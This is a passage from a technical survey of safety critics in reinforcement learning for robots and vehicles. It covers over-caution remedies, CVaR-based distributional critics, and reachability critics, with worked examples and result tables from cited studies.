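All the methods reached the goal in every run of the two goal tasks. USC had the lowest cost in CarGoal2, but its cost of 20.2 was still four times the budget of 5. In CarButton2, the plain critic would be the best method in the table if judged by cost alone, because its cost was zero, but its reward was only 0.11 and it never succeeded. USC's advantage in the button tasks is that it always finished, though in CarButton1 its cost was twice the conservative critic's.

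Ten runs are too few to settle the smaller differences. In CarGoal1, the reported averages and spreads fit only one pattern, in which nine runs with each critic had zero cost and the tenth had a cost of 20 with the conservative critic and 7 with USC. The whole difference therefore comes from one bad run per critic. In CarGoal2, USC's standard deviation was 24.6, larger than its average.

The deployment figures may also use a different unit. If each contact counted as 0.2, as in training, averages over ten runs could be any multiple of 0.02. Every average reported for the car tasks is a multiple of 0.1, which would be very unlikely by chance. This suggests that each contact counted as 1 in deployment, in which case USC's 20.2 would correspond to about 4 on the training scale, within the budget. Bethell and colleagues mention no such change and list the same budgets for both phases. The methods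 can be compared with each other either way, but it is uncertain how they compare with the budget. No other group appears to have published a replication that could settle this.

### Other remedies for over-caution

Researchers disagree about whether overestimating or underestimating danger is the greater problem. Gao and colleagues regard underestimation as a key cause of violations, but found that raising costs indiscriminately does not reliably prevent them. When they replaced their added cost near remembered unsafe states with constants of 3, 5 and 15, the policy performed worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This supports USC's premise that caution has to be selective, although Gao and colleagues add cost near known dangers, while USC concentrates on samples that are both uncertain and costly.

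*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* proposes COX-Q, which changes how the robot explores. Where the estimated cost is above the limit, COX-Q looks for a change of action that should neither reduce reward nor increase cost. It also shortens exploratory steps that would break the limit. On CarButton1 and CarButton2, with a limit of 10 and different rules from those used for USC, its training and test costs both settled below the limit. But the exploration rule made little difference in the navigation tasks. The main obstacle there was that the critic underestimated cost early in training, which is the opposite of the problem USC addresses.

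The rule mattered more in a driving simulator. In 2,000 test runs of an overtaking task, COX-Q had 99 collisions and never ran out of time. ORAC, a method that does not limit the cost of exploration, had 97 collisions and ran out of time 887 times, so its hesitation made it almost no safer. ORAC also had more unsafe events during training, 3,215 compared with 1,665 for COX-Q. Each method was trained only once, but the gap in timeouts is very large.

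Another option is to keep the danger estimate and its uncertainty separate. SEVI, which Shithil and Liu used to teach a robot arm to plug in a USB connector, hands control to a recovery policy if either value is too high. Over their three tasks, using both triggers led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using estimated risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone. The critic with both triggers also raised fewer false alarms than a plain one. With unfamiliar objects and cable layouts, it correctly accepted 91% of safe attempts, compared with 65% for an SQRL-style critic, but it missed 43% of unsafe attempts, compared with 49%.

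## Judging actions by their worst outcomes: distributional critics

The safety critics described so far estimate an average, either the probability of failure or the expected safety cost. Ensembles and conservative losses guard against errors in that average. But even an exact average doesn't show how the costs are spread. A robot that brushes a wall on every trip can have the same average cost as one that is occasionally wrecked. A distributional critic estimates how likely each outcome is, so a robot can compare actions by their bad outcomes.

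### The average of the worst cases

The usual measure for this is CVaR. At level α, it is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose that action A always costs 2, while action B costs 0 in 90% of cases and 15 in the other 10%:

| Level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 15 |

B has the lower average cost, but A is better at a CVaR level of 10%, because the worst tenth of B's outcomes all cost 15. Only a fifth of the worst half of B's outcomes cost 15, so B's CVaR at a level of 50% is 3. As the level approaches zero, CVaR approaches Heger's worst case.

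### How a critic learns a distribution

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, used a distributional critic for a wheeled robot that has to pass a series of waypoints without hitting anything. The Bellman equation for such a critic looks familiar:

Z(s, a) = r + γ × Z(s′, a′)

Here Z is the return itself, which varies from one attempt to the next. The two sides of the equation must have the same distribution, not just the same average.

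The critic represents this distribution by its quantiles. The 10% quantile is the value that the return falls below in 10% of cases. The network takes a fraction τ as an extra input and outputs the τ-quantile. For each recorded step, the training program draws 16 fractions for the estimates and 16 for the targets, then compares every estimate with every target. Each target above an estimate pulls the estimate up with weight τ, and each target below pulls it down with weight 1 − τ. For τ = 0.1, the estimate settles where a tenth of the targets lie below it, because nine targets above then balance one below (9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9).

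To compute CVaR at 25%, the program draws fractions between 0 and 0.25 and averages the critic's outputs at those fractions. The average covers the lower end of the distribution because low returns are worse, whereas for costs it covers the upper end.

### One policy with an adjustable level of caution

A cautious robot may refuse to enter a narrow passage that a bolder one would get through, so the right level of caution depends on the place. Choi and colleagues extended a distributional version of SAC that has to train a separate policy for each level. They instead give the level, β, to both the policy and the critic as an input. The critic's input includes β because the return depends on how cautiously the robot continues after its first action.

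During training, the program picks a random β for each episode. When it later reuses a recorded step, it can keep the original β or draw a new one. If it draws a new one, a crash under a bold version of the policy also trains the cautious versions. After training, the user sets β and can change it without retraining.

Choi and colleagues also tried a power-law measure, which keeps every outcome in the average but gives the bad ones more weight. At a setting of −1, the worst 29% of outcomes receive half of the total weight.

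The robot loses 10 points of reward for a collision, gains 10 for reaching the goal, and also earns reward for moving towards the next waypoint. It has no separate safety critic, so a bad outcome can be a slow trip as well as a crash.

### Collisions in simulation and in an office

Choi and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 simulated episodes and tested it for 500 episodes in 50 new environments. In the "narrow" setting, the robot could sense only what was in front of it. In the "sparse" setting, it had 18 distance readings spread all around. The table shows the average number of collisions and the average reward per episode. SAC is the ordinary algorithm with an average-based critic:

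| Agent | Collisions, narrow | Reward, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |
| Average-based, double collision penalty | 1.58 | 488 | 0.81 | 506 |
| CVaR at 100% | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| CVaR at 75% | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| CVaR at 50% | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| CVaR at 25% | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| Power law at −1.5 | 0.48 | 512 | 0.17 | 479 |

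Lowering the CVaR level mostly reduced collisions, as intended. In the narrow setting, however, lowering it from 50% to 25% reduced reward without further reducing collisions.

Much of the improvement over SAC did not come from caution. CVaR at 100% is the average, which adds no caution, yet the distributional agent still had far fewer collisions than SAC. In the sparse setting, that reduction accounts for about three quarters of the difference between SAC and CVaR at 25%. Learning the whole distribution may train a better network, although Choi and colleagues note that there is little evidence to explain why.

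Drawing a new β for each reused step also reduced collisions. Averaged over the β levels that the separately trained policies also used, it gave 0.64 collisions per episode in the narrow setting and 0.26 in the sparse one. Keeping the original β gave 0.95 and 0.44, and training a separate policy for each level gave 0.91 and 0.68.

Choi and colleagues tested each agent on a real robot, running it once in each direction along a 53.7-metre office course. SAC collided five times in its two runs. Eight risk-averse agents, four of them with an adjustable β, collided twice in total over 16 runs, and most were about as fast as SAC. Two runs per agent are too few to rank the risk-averse agents, but as a group they collided far less often than SAC.

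### A budget for the worst episodes

A safety critic can learn a distribution too. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, which keeps reward and safety cost separate and sets a budget for the CVaR of the cost. Its critic estimates the mean and variance of the total future cost and treats the distribution as a bell curve (a Gaussian). CVaR then has a simple formula:

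CVaR = mean + k × standard deviation

The factor k depends only on the level. It is 0.20 at 90%, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. The Lagrange multiplier rises when this estimate exceeds the budget.

The variance has a Bellman equation of its own. For a step that costs c, the average square of the total cost is

c² + 2γc × (average of Q′) + γ² × (average of V′ + Q′²)

where Q′ and V′ are the mean and variance of the future cost at the next step. Subtracting the square of the current mean gives the current variance.

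Yang and colleagues tested the method in a simulator where a robot drives to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a hazard. The budget was 15 per episode. They trained each method three times and tested it in 300 episodes:

| Method | Average cost | Average over the worst 10% | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, no safety mechanism | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC with a budget for the average | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
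| WCSAC at 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC at 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC at 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The method with a limit on average cost met that limit, but its worst episodes had far higher costs than those of the robot that ignored safety. Only WCSAC at 10% kept the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within 15, and it earned the least reward.

### When CVaR adds nothing to the average

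In three of these rows, the average over the worst 10% is about ten times the overall average. This happens when at least nine in ten episodes have zero cost, so the worst tenth contains all the cost. CVaR is then the average divided by α. Keeping the 10% CVaR below 15 therefore means keeping the average below 1.5, which an ordinary Lagrange method could also try to do. Yang and colleagues did not test such a method with that stricter limit, so their experiment does not show whether the tail measure itself made the robot safer.

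For a collision that either happens or doesn't, the limitation is exact. Let a collision cost 1 and everything else 0, and let p be the probability of a collision. If p is below α, the worst fraction α contains all the collisions and some harmless outcomes, so its average is p/α. If p is above α, it contains only collisions. Therefore

CVaR = the smaller of 1 and p/α

In the doorway, this gives:

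| Level α | Fast (p = 0.20) | Slow (p = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 |

CVaR ranks actions exactly as p does when p is below α, but it doesn't distinguish between actions whose p is above α. At a level of 0.5%, it gives the robot no reason to prefer driving slowly, although that is twenty times safer. A designer who cares only about whether a collision happens can put a limit on p instead.

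Tail measures become useful when some collisions are worse than others. Suppose the harm of a collision is the square of the impact speed. On one route, the robot hits something at 0.5 m/s in 8% of trips, and on another it hits something at 1 m/s in 2% of trips. The average harm is 0.02 on both routes, and CVaR at 10% is 0.2 on both. CVaR at 2% is 0.25 on the first route and 1 on the second. The level has to be lower than the share of trips that cause harm, or CVaR only rescales the average.

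Outcomes also varied by degree for Choi and colleagues' robot, which could collide several times in an episode and make different amounts of progress. If outcomes had differed only in whether a single collision occurred, lowering the level from 100% to 50% would have been equivalent to doubling the collision penalty. In the narrow setting, however, doubling the penalty reduced collisions only from 1.60 to 1.58, while lowering the level reduced them from 1.15 to 0.59.

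### Bell curves and quantiles

A bell curve can be a poor model of accidents. Action B from the first example has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5. The Gaussian formula estimates its CVaR at 10% as 9.4, but the true value is 15. With a budget of 10, the robot would wrongly accept B. At 50%, the formula overestimates the CVaR, giving 5.1 instead of 3.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, therefore compared the Gaussian critic with one that learns quantiles. In a toy game whose total costs fell into two clusters, the Gaussian critic broke the limit at strict levels, while the quantile critic kept to it at every level tested. They then tried a harder task, in which a simulated car had to press the right button among hazards and moving objects, with a budget of 25:

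| Critic and level | Average cost | Average over the worst half | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety mechanism | 201.1 | 247.1 | 21.4 |
| Gaussian, 100% | 65.0 | 80.9 | 11.5 |
| Gaussian, 50% | 58.5 | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| Quantile, 100% | 24.0 | 32.3 | 1.4 |
| Quantile, 50% | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.6 |

The quantile critic met its budget at both levels, but at 50% the car earned only 3% of the unconstrained reward. The shape of the tail cannot explain the whole difference between the critics, because at 100% both only have to estimate the average, and the Gaussian critic still exceeded the budget by a wide margin. Its multiplier soon fell to a low value, apparently because the critic rated an unsafe policy as safe. Conservative critics are meant to correct this same underestimation.

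The Gaussian approach came from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019), which applied CVaR to the return of a simulated car and gave the policy the CVaR level as an input, as Choi's group later did. In traffic faster or denser than in training, the policy at its most cautious setting completed every left turn without a collision. When merging onto a highway, it collided in at most 1% of trials but completed only 1% to 7% of merges. A setting of 0.6 kept collisions at or below 2% and completed 70% to 94% of merges. These settings may not be true CVaR levels, because the printed formula omits a step. If the program follows the formula as printed, settings from 0.02 to 1 correspond to levels from about 51% to 84%.

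### Why the safest next step can spoil the trip

A robot that minimises CVaR from scratch at every step can end up with a worse CVaR for the whole trip. This example adapts one from Lim and Malik's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*. On 80% of trips, a corridor is clear and the robot incurs no cost. On the other 20%, boxes block the way. The robot can squeeze past them, with a 20% chance of a crash that costs 100, or push through them, which always costs 95.

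| Plan | CVaR at 10%, judged at the boxes | CVaR at 10%, judged for the whole trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squeeze past | 100 | 40 |
| Push through | 95 | 95 |

At the boxes, the alternative to pushing through has a 20% chance of a crash, so its worst tenth of outcomes are all crashes and pushing through looks better. But only 4% of all trips would end in a crash, so the alternative's CVaR over whole trips is 0.04 × 100 / 0.1 = 40. Pushing through also has a much higher average cost, 19 per trip compared with 4.

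The two judgements differ because they concern different sets of outcomes. The worst tenth of the outcomes at the boxes is only the worst 2% of all trips. Lim and Malik prove that the usual distributional method, which picks the action with the best CVaR in each state, can fail to find the best policy for the whole trip. Choi's and Tang's groups also train their policies on a CVaR computed separately in each state, so those policies have no guarantee for a whole trip.

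One solution uses a different formula for CVaR:

CVaR = lowest value, over all b, of b + (average cost in excess of b) / α

For a fixed b, the robot only has to minimise the expected excess. With b = 0, the excess averages 4 for squeezing past and 19 for pushing through, so the robot squeezes past. In longer tasks, it subtracts each cost from b and treats the remaining budget as part of its state, so an ordinary Bellman equation works again. The best action can now depend on the past, since a robot that has used up its budget may have to act differently from one that has not.

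In the original version of this method, the robot learns the excess only at the end of the trip. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) penalizes each step for the part of its cost that exceeds the remaining budget, which gives the robot feedback along the way. Its algorithms divide the budget into discrete levels and store values in tables, so they are still far from ready for a robot with a camera.

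Another proposal was to adjust the level α at each step. For example, the worst tenth of all trips would correspond to half of the trips that reach the boxes. According to Muni and colleagues, later work found that this approach can miss the best policy. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) offers a distributional method with convergence guarantees for a broader class of whole-trip risk measures.

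Designers can also define risk step by step, by applying CVaR at each step and working backward from the last. This avoids changes of plan, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that it compounds the caution. At a level of 50%, the robot plans as if the worst half of outcomes occurs at every step. Over ten independent steps, that happens in about one trip in a thousand.

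### Recent tests on boats and drones

Caution can even increase collisions if the critic learned from a bolder policy. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, simulated a boat that steers between obstacles through currents it cannot sense. They trained a quantile critic without any caution and applied CVaR only when choosing actions afterwards. The table shows the share of trips that reached the goal:

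| Level when choosing actions | Easy course | Hard course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| 75% | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| 25% | 30.7% | 17.3% |

Almost all the failures on the easy course were collisions or departures from the permitted area. Tang and colleagues had warned against this use of a critic. The critic's distribution describes the outcomes if the robot takes one action and then returns to its original policy, but the robot chooses cautiously at every step.

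Zhang and colleagues' method randomly varies the weights of the quantiles during training, so that the boat tries actions suited to different attitudes to risk. Once trained, the boat chooses actions using the least favourable weights within a small distance of equal weights. The full method raised success on the hard course to 86.7%, but the new training alone, without the added caution, reached 82.7%. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, that caution lowers an action's value by only a tenth of a standard deviation, about as much as CVaR at 95%.

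In a second simulation, a drone flew among indoor obstacles. The new method succeeded in 84.3% of flights, compared with 70.2% for the best fixed CVaR level with the older training. The collision rate did not fall (7.0% compared with 6.2%), so the improvement came from having fewer flights that neither collided nor reached the goal. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on physical robots.

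Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, combined a quantile safety critic with a Lagrange multiplier based on the CVaR of recent episodes. Their method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They also changed how the reward critics learn, so the CVaR budget may not be the only reason for this result.

### Dangers missing from the training data

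The spread of a learned distribution measures only outcome uncertainty, as does the variance that an ordinary network can output. When an agent encounters its first closed glass door, the critic may therefore predict a narrow distribution around safe passage.

A lower CVaR level doesn't correct this. CVaR at level α is the worst average possible if each outcome can be up to 1/α times as likely as the critic estimates. At 10%, an outcome with an estimated probability of 2% can count as if it had a probability of 20%. An outcome with an estimated probability of zero stays at zero at any level, so CVaR can protect a robot whose critic underestimates a danger, but not one whose critic leaves it out.

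Detecting such gaps requires either a measure of model uncertainty, such as disagreement among several distributional critics, or a separate novelty detector. Yang and colleagues leave model uncertainty to future work and acknowledge that their method cannot ensure safety during training.

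## States from which a collision is unavoidable: reachability critics

A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If there is a wall 20 metres ahead and no room to steer, every action leads to a crash, although the car will not reach the wall for another 1.4 seconds. A critic cannot help at that point, however well it describes the distribution of outcomes, so the warning has to come earlier, while some action still avoids the wall.

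In the university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac (2022) distinguishes failure states, which the system must never reach, from states in which it can no longer avoid reaching a failure state. We call the second kind doomed states. SQRL's safety proof assumed that there were none. The aim of reachability analysis is to find them.

### The smallest margin on the way

The method starts from a margin function g(s), which is positive in permitted states and negative in failure states. For the car, g is the distance to the wall, and it becomes negative if the calculation lets the car carry on past the wall. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the car will meet from then on if it avoids the wall as well as it can. With full braking, that is the distance minus speed²/16:

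| Speed | Distance to wall | Time to wall at this speed | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 1.5 s | +5 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 1.0 s | −5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 1.0 s | +3.75 m |

A negative value means that the car can no longer avoid a collision. At their current speeds, both cars are one second from hitting the wall, but the one 10 metres away can still stop and the one 20 metres away cannot. Neither distance nor time to collision is enough on its own to determine whether a car can stop.

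The full name, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, comes from the differential equation that this value satisfies in continuous time. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the value for the best possible control against the worst possible disturbance. If ice could reduce the car's braking to 5 m/s², its worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s is 40 metres, and the value in the first row falls from +5 to −10.

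Classical solvers compute the value on a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, a two-dimensional grid of speed and distance has 10,000 points, while a six-dimensional grid has a trillion. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of this approach at six dimensions.

### Learning the value from experience

The smallest margin on a trip is either the margin now or the smallest one later, which gives a Bellman equation:

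V(s) = min( g(s), max V(s′) )

The maximum runs over the actions available now. For a car parked 10 metres from the wall, the equation says V = min(10, V), which is true of any number up to 10. Geibel and Wysotzki's undiscounted equation has the same problem with a robot that stands still. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved it with a discount factor:

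V(s) = (1 − γ) × g(s) + γ × min( g(s), max V(s′) )

Now only V = 10 fits the parked car, and repeated updates of a table converge to the one solution from any starting estimate.

The price is a distortion, which the doomed car shows. The table follows it in half-second steps under full braking. The true value is −5 in every row, and the calculation runs from the bottom up:

| Time | Distance to wall | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
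| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 20 m | **+0.03** | −4.45 |
| 0.5 s | 11 m | −2.19 | −4.70 |
| 1.0 s | 4 m | −3.66 | −4.86 |
| 1.5 s | −1 m | −4.51 | −4.95 |
| 2.0 s | −4 m | −4.90 | −4.99 |
| 2.5 s (stopped) | −5 m | −5 | −5 |

At 2.0 seconds, for example, the value with γ = 0.9 is 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.9. In the top row, the large margins at the start raise the estimate just above zero, so a filter with a threshold of zero would accept a state from which the car must crash. Since a discounted episode might end before the car reaches the wall, even a perfectly trained discounted critic can err only by overestimating safety. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that the error disappears as γ approaches 1.

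Fisac and colleagues compared their learned values with exact solutions of small problems. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions, far too many to solve for on a grid.

### Minimum or sum, best avoidance or current policy

Most reinforcement learning adds up rewards or costs over time, which Fisac and colleagues consider unsuitable for reasoning about safety. If a critic added up safety margins, nineteen steps with 30 metres to spare would outweigh one step 5 metres inside a wall. Adding up only the violations avoids this problem but mixes severity with duration. Twenty steps 0.1 metres over a boundary then have the same total as one step 2 metres over, although the minimum margin is −0.1 metres in the first case and −2 metres in the second.

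SQRL's critic avoids both problems because it counts a single failure that ends the episode. It is closely related to Fisac and colleagues' critic. If their equation uses a failure signal of 0 or 1 instead of the margin, and minimum and maximum are swapped because high values now mean danger, it gives 1 in a failure state and γ times the next value elsewhere. This is SQRL's rule with the best next action instead of the policy's. The margin adds information about near misses. SQRL's signal is 0 whether a robot passes a post at 2 metres or at 2 centimetres, so the critic learns nothing about that post until the robot hits it.

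Margins work less well when outcomes are random, so they suit a braking car better than a robot whose wheels slip unpredictably. If the doorway robot, driving fast, clears the frame by 10 cm in 80% of passages and overlaps it by 5 cm in the other 20%, its smallest margins average +7 cm, which looks safe. Ganai and colleagues warn that such an average is useless for a constraint that must always hold. Assuming the worst disturbance instead makes slow driving look as unsafe as fast driving, which is also the weakness of Heger's worst-case rule. The survey's remedy is to go back to a signal of 0 or 1 and learn the lowest achievable probability of failure.

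Fisac and colleagues' critic also differs from SQRL's in assuming that the car takes the best possible action to avoid a collision. From 30 metres at 20 m/s, a car that brakes immediately stops 5 metres short of the wall, so the best value is +5. A policy that always brakes half a second late travels 10 metres before braking and ends up 5 metres past the wall, so a critic of that policy should output −5. The state is safe if an emergency brake takes over but not if the late-braking policy keeps control, so which estimate is more useful depends on what controls the car next.

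A reachability critic assumes the agent will avoid collisions as well as possible, so a poor early policy doesn't make nearly every state look dangerous, which is what happened with SQRL early in training. But the maximum over actions tends to select actions whose safety the critic overestimates, the same effect that makes ordinary safety critics underestimate cost.

### A critic with only two values

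Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, object that discounting forces designers to add cautious thresholds, with no clear rule for choosing them. They drop both the discount and the margin. Their critic b(s, a) is 1 if failure has become unavoidable and 0 if the agent can still avoid it forever:

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × min b(s′, a′)

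Here i(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 otherwise, and the minimum runs over the next actions. An action is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action after it is unsafe. The critic does not discount an unavoidable crash, however many steps away it is.

Without a discount, the equation again has several solutions. Castellano and colleagues prove that, when movement has no randomness, all but one are safe to use. The states that such a solution labels safe form a region where the agent can stay forever without failing, and which it cannot enter from outside. Such a solution may therefore label a safe region unsafe, but it never labels a state safe if failure is unavoidable from there. For the braking car to be labeled safe, some next state would also have to be labeled safe, and so on until the car was inside the wall, where i(s) = 1 makes that label impossible.

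The exception is the solution that labels everything unsafe. It is consistent, because if every next action is unsafe then so is the current one, and Fontanari and colleagues' undiscounted critic reached this solution. Castellano and colleagues prevent this by giving the network examples already known to be safe. The agent explores by choosing at random among the actions labelled safe. The program uses the equation to label the recorded steps, trains the network as a classifier until it reproduces every label, and then recomputes the labels. It repeats this until the recomputed labels agree with the network.

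Their test was a pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal, with known-safe examples near the upright position. Over five runs, the binary critic led to significantly fewer failures during training than Fisac and colleagues' discounted critic with γ = 0.9999. After training, the binary critic was almost perfectly safe. The discounted critic matched that only with strict thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

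Part of the difference during training may come from how the agents explored. Under the listed settings, the comparison agent was still exploring on 57% of steps at the end. If it drew those actions from all five torques rather than only those its critic accepted, many of its falls are weak evidence about the critic. The theorem also requires the equation to hold in every state, but the program can check it only on recorded steps. A pendulum has only two state dimensions.

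Other papers keep the margin and try to avoid the effects of discounting. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) learns the undiscounted value over a limited horizon, computing values backward from the last step so that they need no discount to converge. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) constructs a discounted equation that preserves the boundary between the two kinds of state, and reports close agreement with classical solutions.

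### An emergency on a slippery road

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a reachability critic to a full-size car. An obstacle stands 40 metres ahead on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. At 15 m/s, the car would need about 38 metres to stop, but the lengths of the car and the obstacle leave only about 35 metres between them. The car therefore has to steer around the obstacle without skidding and return to its lane.

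Jiang and colleagues compute separate margins for collisions and skids. The collision margin measures how far the rectangles around the car and the obstacle are from overlapping, and the skid margin measures how far the car's sideways motion is from instability. They scale both margins and combine them with a smooth maximum. Their sign convention is the reverse of the one above, so negative numbers are safe, and the value is the worst violation still to come.

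The data for learning this value came from five professional drivers, who made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car. Mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million samples, 35% of them from runs that ended in a collision. The critic learned from this fixed dataset using Fisac and colleagues' equation with γ = 0.99. The states with a value of zero or less make up the "motion safety set".

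The program might overrate actions that no driver tried, so it estimates each state's value from the recorded actions, giving the safer ones a weight of 0.8 and the riskier ones 0.2. For example, if drivers in some state chose equally often between a safer action with a value of −1 and a riskier one with a value of +1, the state's value settles at −0.6, which is between the drivers' best value (−1) and their average (0).

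The theory also accounts for the worst possible disturbance, but the training target uses only the next state the car reached. The learned set therefore reflects the disturbances in the recordings and does not protect against worse ones.

A second round of training, in simulation, turns the value into a safety cost:

cost = V / ε, limited to the range from 0 to 1

With ε = 0.5, a value of −0.2 has a cost of 0, a value of 0.1 has a cost of 0.2, and any value above 0.5 has a cost of 1. The policy learns with SAC, using Stooke and colleagues' damped multiplier to try to keep the discounted sum of these costs within a budget of 1. The critic takes the worst moment over time, but the constraint adds up the costs of all steps, so a policy can stay within its budget and still spend one step at full cost, or ten steps at a tenth of it, in states from which the critic classifies a collision as unavoidable.

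Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. One computes the cost from the current margin alone, so the cost stays at zero until the car touches something or becomes unstable. The other keeps the learned set but uses the standard multiplier. Each was tested with ten random seeds:

| Version | No collision | Reached the goal | Worst value on the way | Average steering angle |
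| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned set, damped multiplier | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | 0.093 rad |
| Current margin, damped multiplier | 100% | 70% | −0.001 | 0.103 rad |
| Learned set, standard multiplier | 100% | 90% | −0.017 | 0.115 rad |

No version hit the obstacle, so the experiment gives no evidence that the learned set prevents collisions. The versions differed in how often they went on to reach the goal, which meant getting to the 80-metre mark without leaving the road or turning too far. Even that difference could be due to chance, because if three failures fell at random among the twenty runs of the first two versions, all three would be in the second version's runs about one time in ten. The full method does better in the "worst value" column, but those values come from the same critic that supplied the method's training cost.

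Jiang and colleagues tested the policy on a real low-grip surface with electronic stability control off, and it drove around the obstacle from about 15 m/s. Compared with a conventional planner that follows its path by MPC, the policy reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 m/s, the peak rate of turning from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second, and the largest steering angle from 11.25 to 4.96 degrees. The differences in smoothness are large, but they come from one comparison in which both the policy and the planner avoided the obstacle. The planner also differs from the policy in every component, so the result cannot be credited to reachability alone.

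### Sharing the steering with a driver

A value that shows how close the car is to being doomed can also decide when a machine should help a human driver. Two of the same researchers had tried this earlier. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, trained a similar critic on more than 300 recorded manoeuvres and used it to divide control of the steering:

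steering = w × machine's angle + (1 − w) × driver's angle

The weight w depends on two scores. The first reflects how far the car is from the doomed states. The second is the critic's value for the driver's action divided by its value for the best action. If the best action has a value of −10 and the driver's has −3, the ratio is 0.3, and a driver who does the best possible thing gets 1. After rescaling both scores to lie between 0 and 1, the program sets

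w = (1 − first score) × (1 − second score)

but never lets w fall below a fixed minimum. With scores of 0.3 and 0.2, w is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so a driver steering 2 degrees and a machine steering 10 degrees produce about 6.5 degrees. With the car far from danger and a first score of 0.95, w cannot exceed 0.05 unless the minimum is higher. The machine thus takes substantial control only near the doomed states, though because of the minimum it never lets go completely.

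Zhao and colleagues compared their method in simulation with plain SAC and with a method that represents danger as a field around the obstacle:

| Method | Success, driver's ratio 0.3 | Success, driver's ratio 0.7 | Gap between driver's and machine's steering, ratio 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 83.7% | 100% | 24.1% |
| Danger field | 89.2% | 100% | 26.3% |
| Reachability | 93.4% | 100% | 17.9% |

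The critic helped most with inattentive drivers and interfered less with attentive ones. Zhao and colleagues describe avoiding states where a collision is unavoidable as a hard constraint, but in training they implement it as a large penalty at the end of the episode, with a smaller one for coming close. The remaining 6.6% of failures are unsurprising, since a penalty discourages entering these states but doesn't prevent it.

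They also tested a real car in which the assistance started only when the value had reached −1, just before a collision became unavoidable. There was one result for each of two drivers with each method. Neither driver hit anything with the reachability method, and one scraped the car's side with the danger field. Four results are too few to establish a difference in collision rates, but they do show that the controller can work very close to the boundary. Its calculations never took longer than 8.79 of the 10 milliseconds available.

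### What the margin costs

SQRL requires only a label for whether the robot has failed, while a reachability critic with margins requires a number for every state. In both driving studies, computing that number required the obstacle's shape and position. A robot with only a camera must estimate these first, and any error in the estimates affects the critic.

With discounting, a designer can unintentionally move the learned boundary by changing the scale of the margin. Suppose the designer of the braking car caps the margin at 5 metres, reasoning that any greater distance is equally comfortable. The cap doesn't change which states lead unavoidably to a collision. But with γ = 0.9, it changes the value at 20 metres from +0.03 to −2.01, and the critic now classifies that state correctly.

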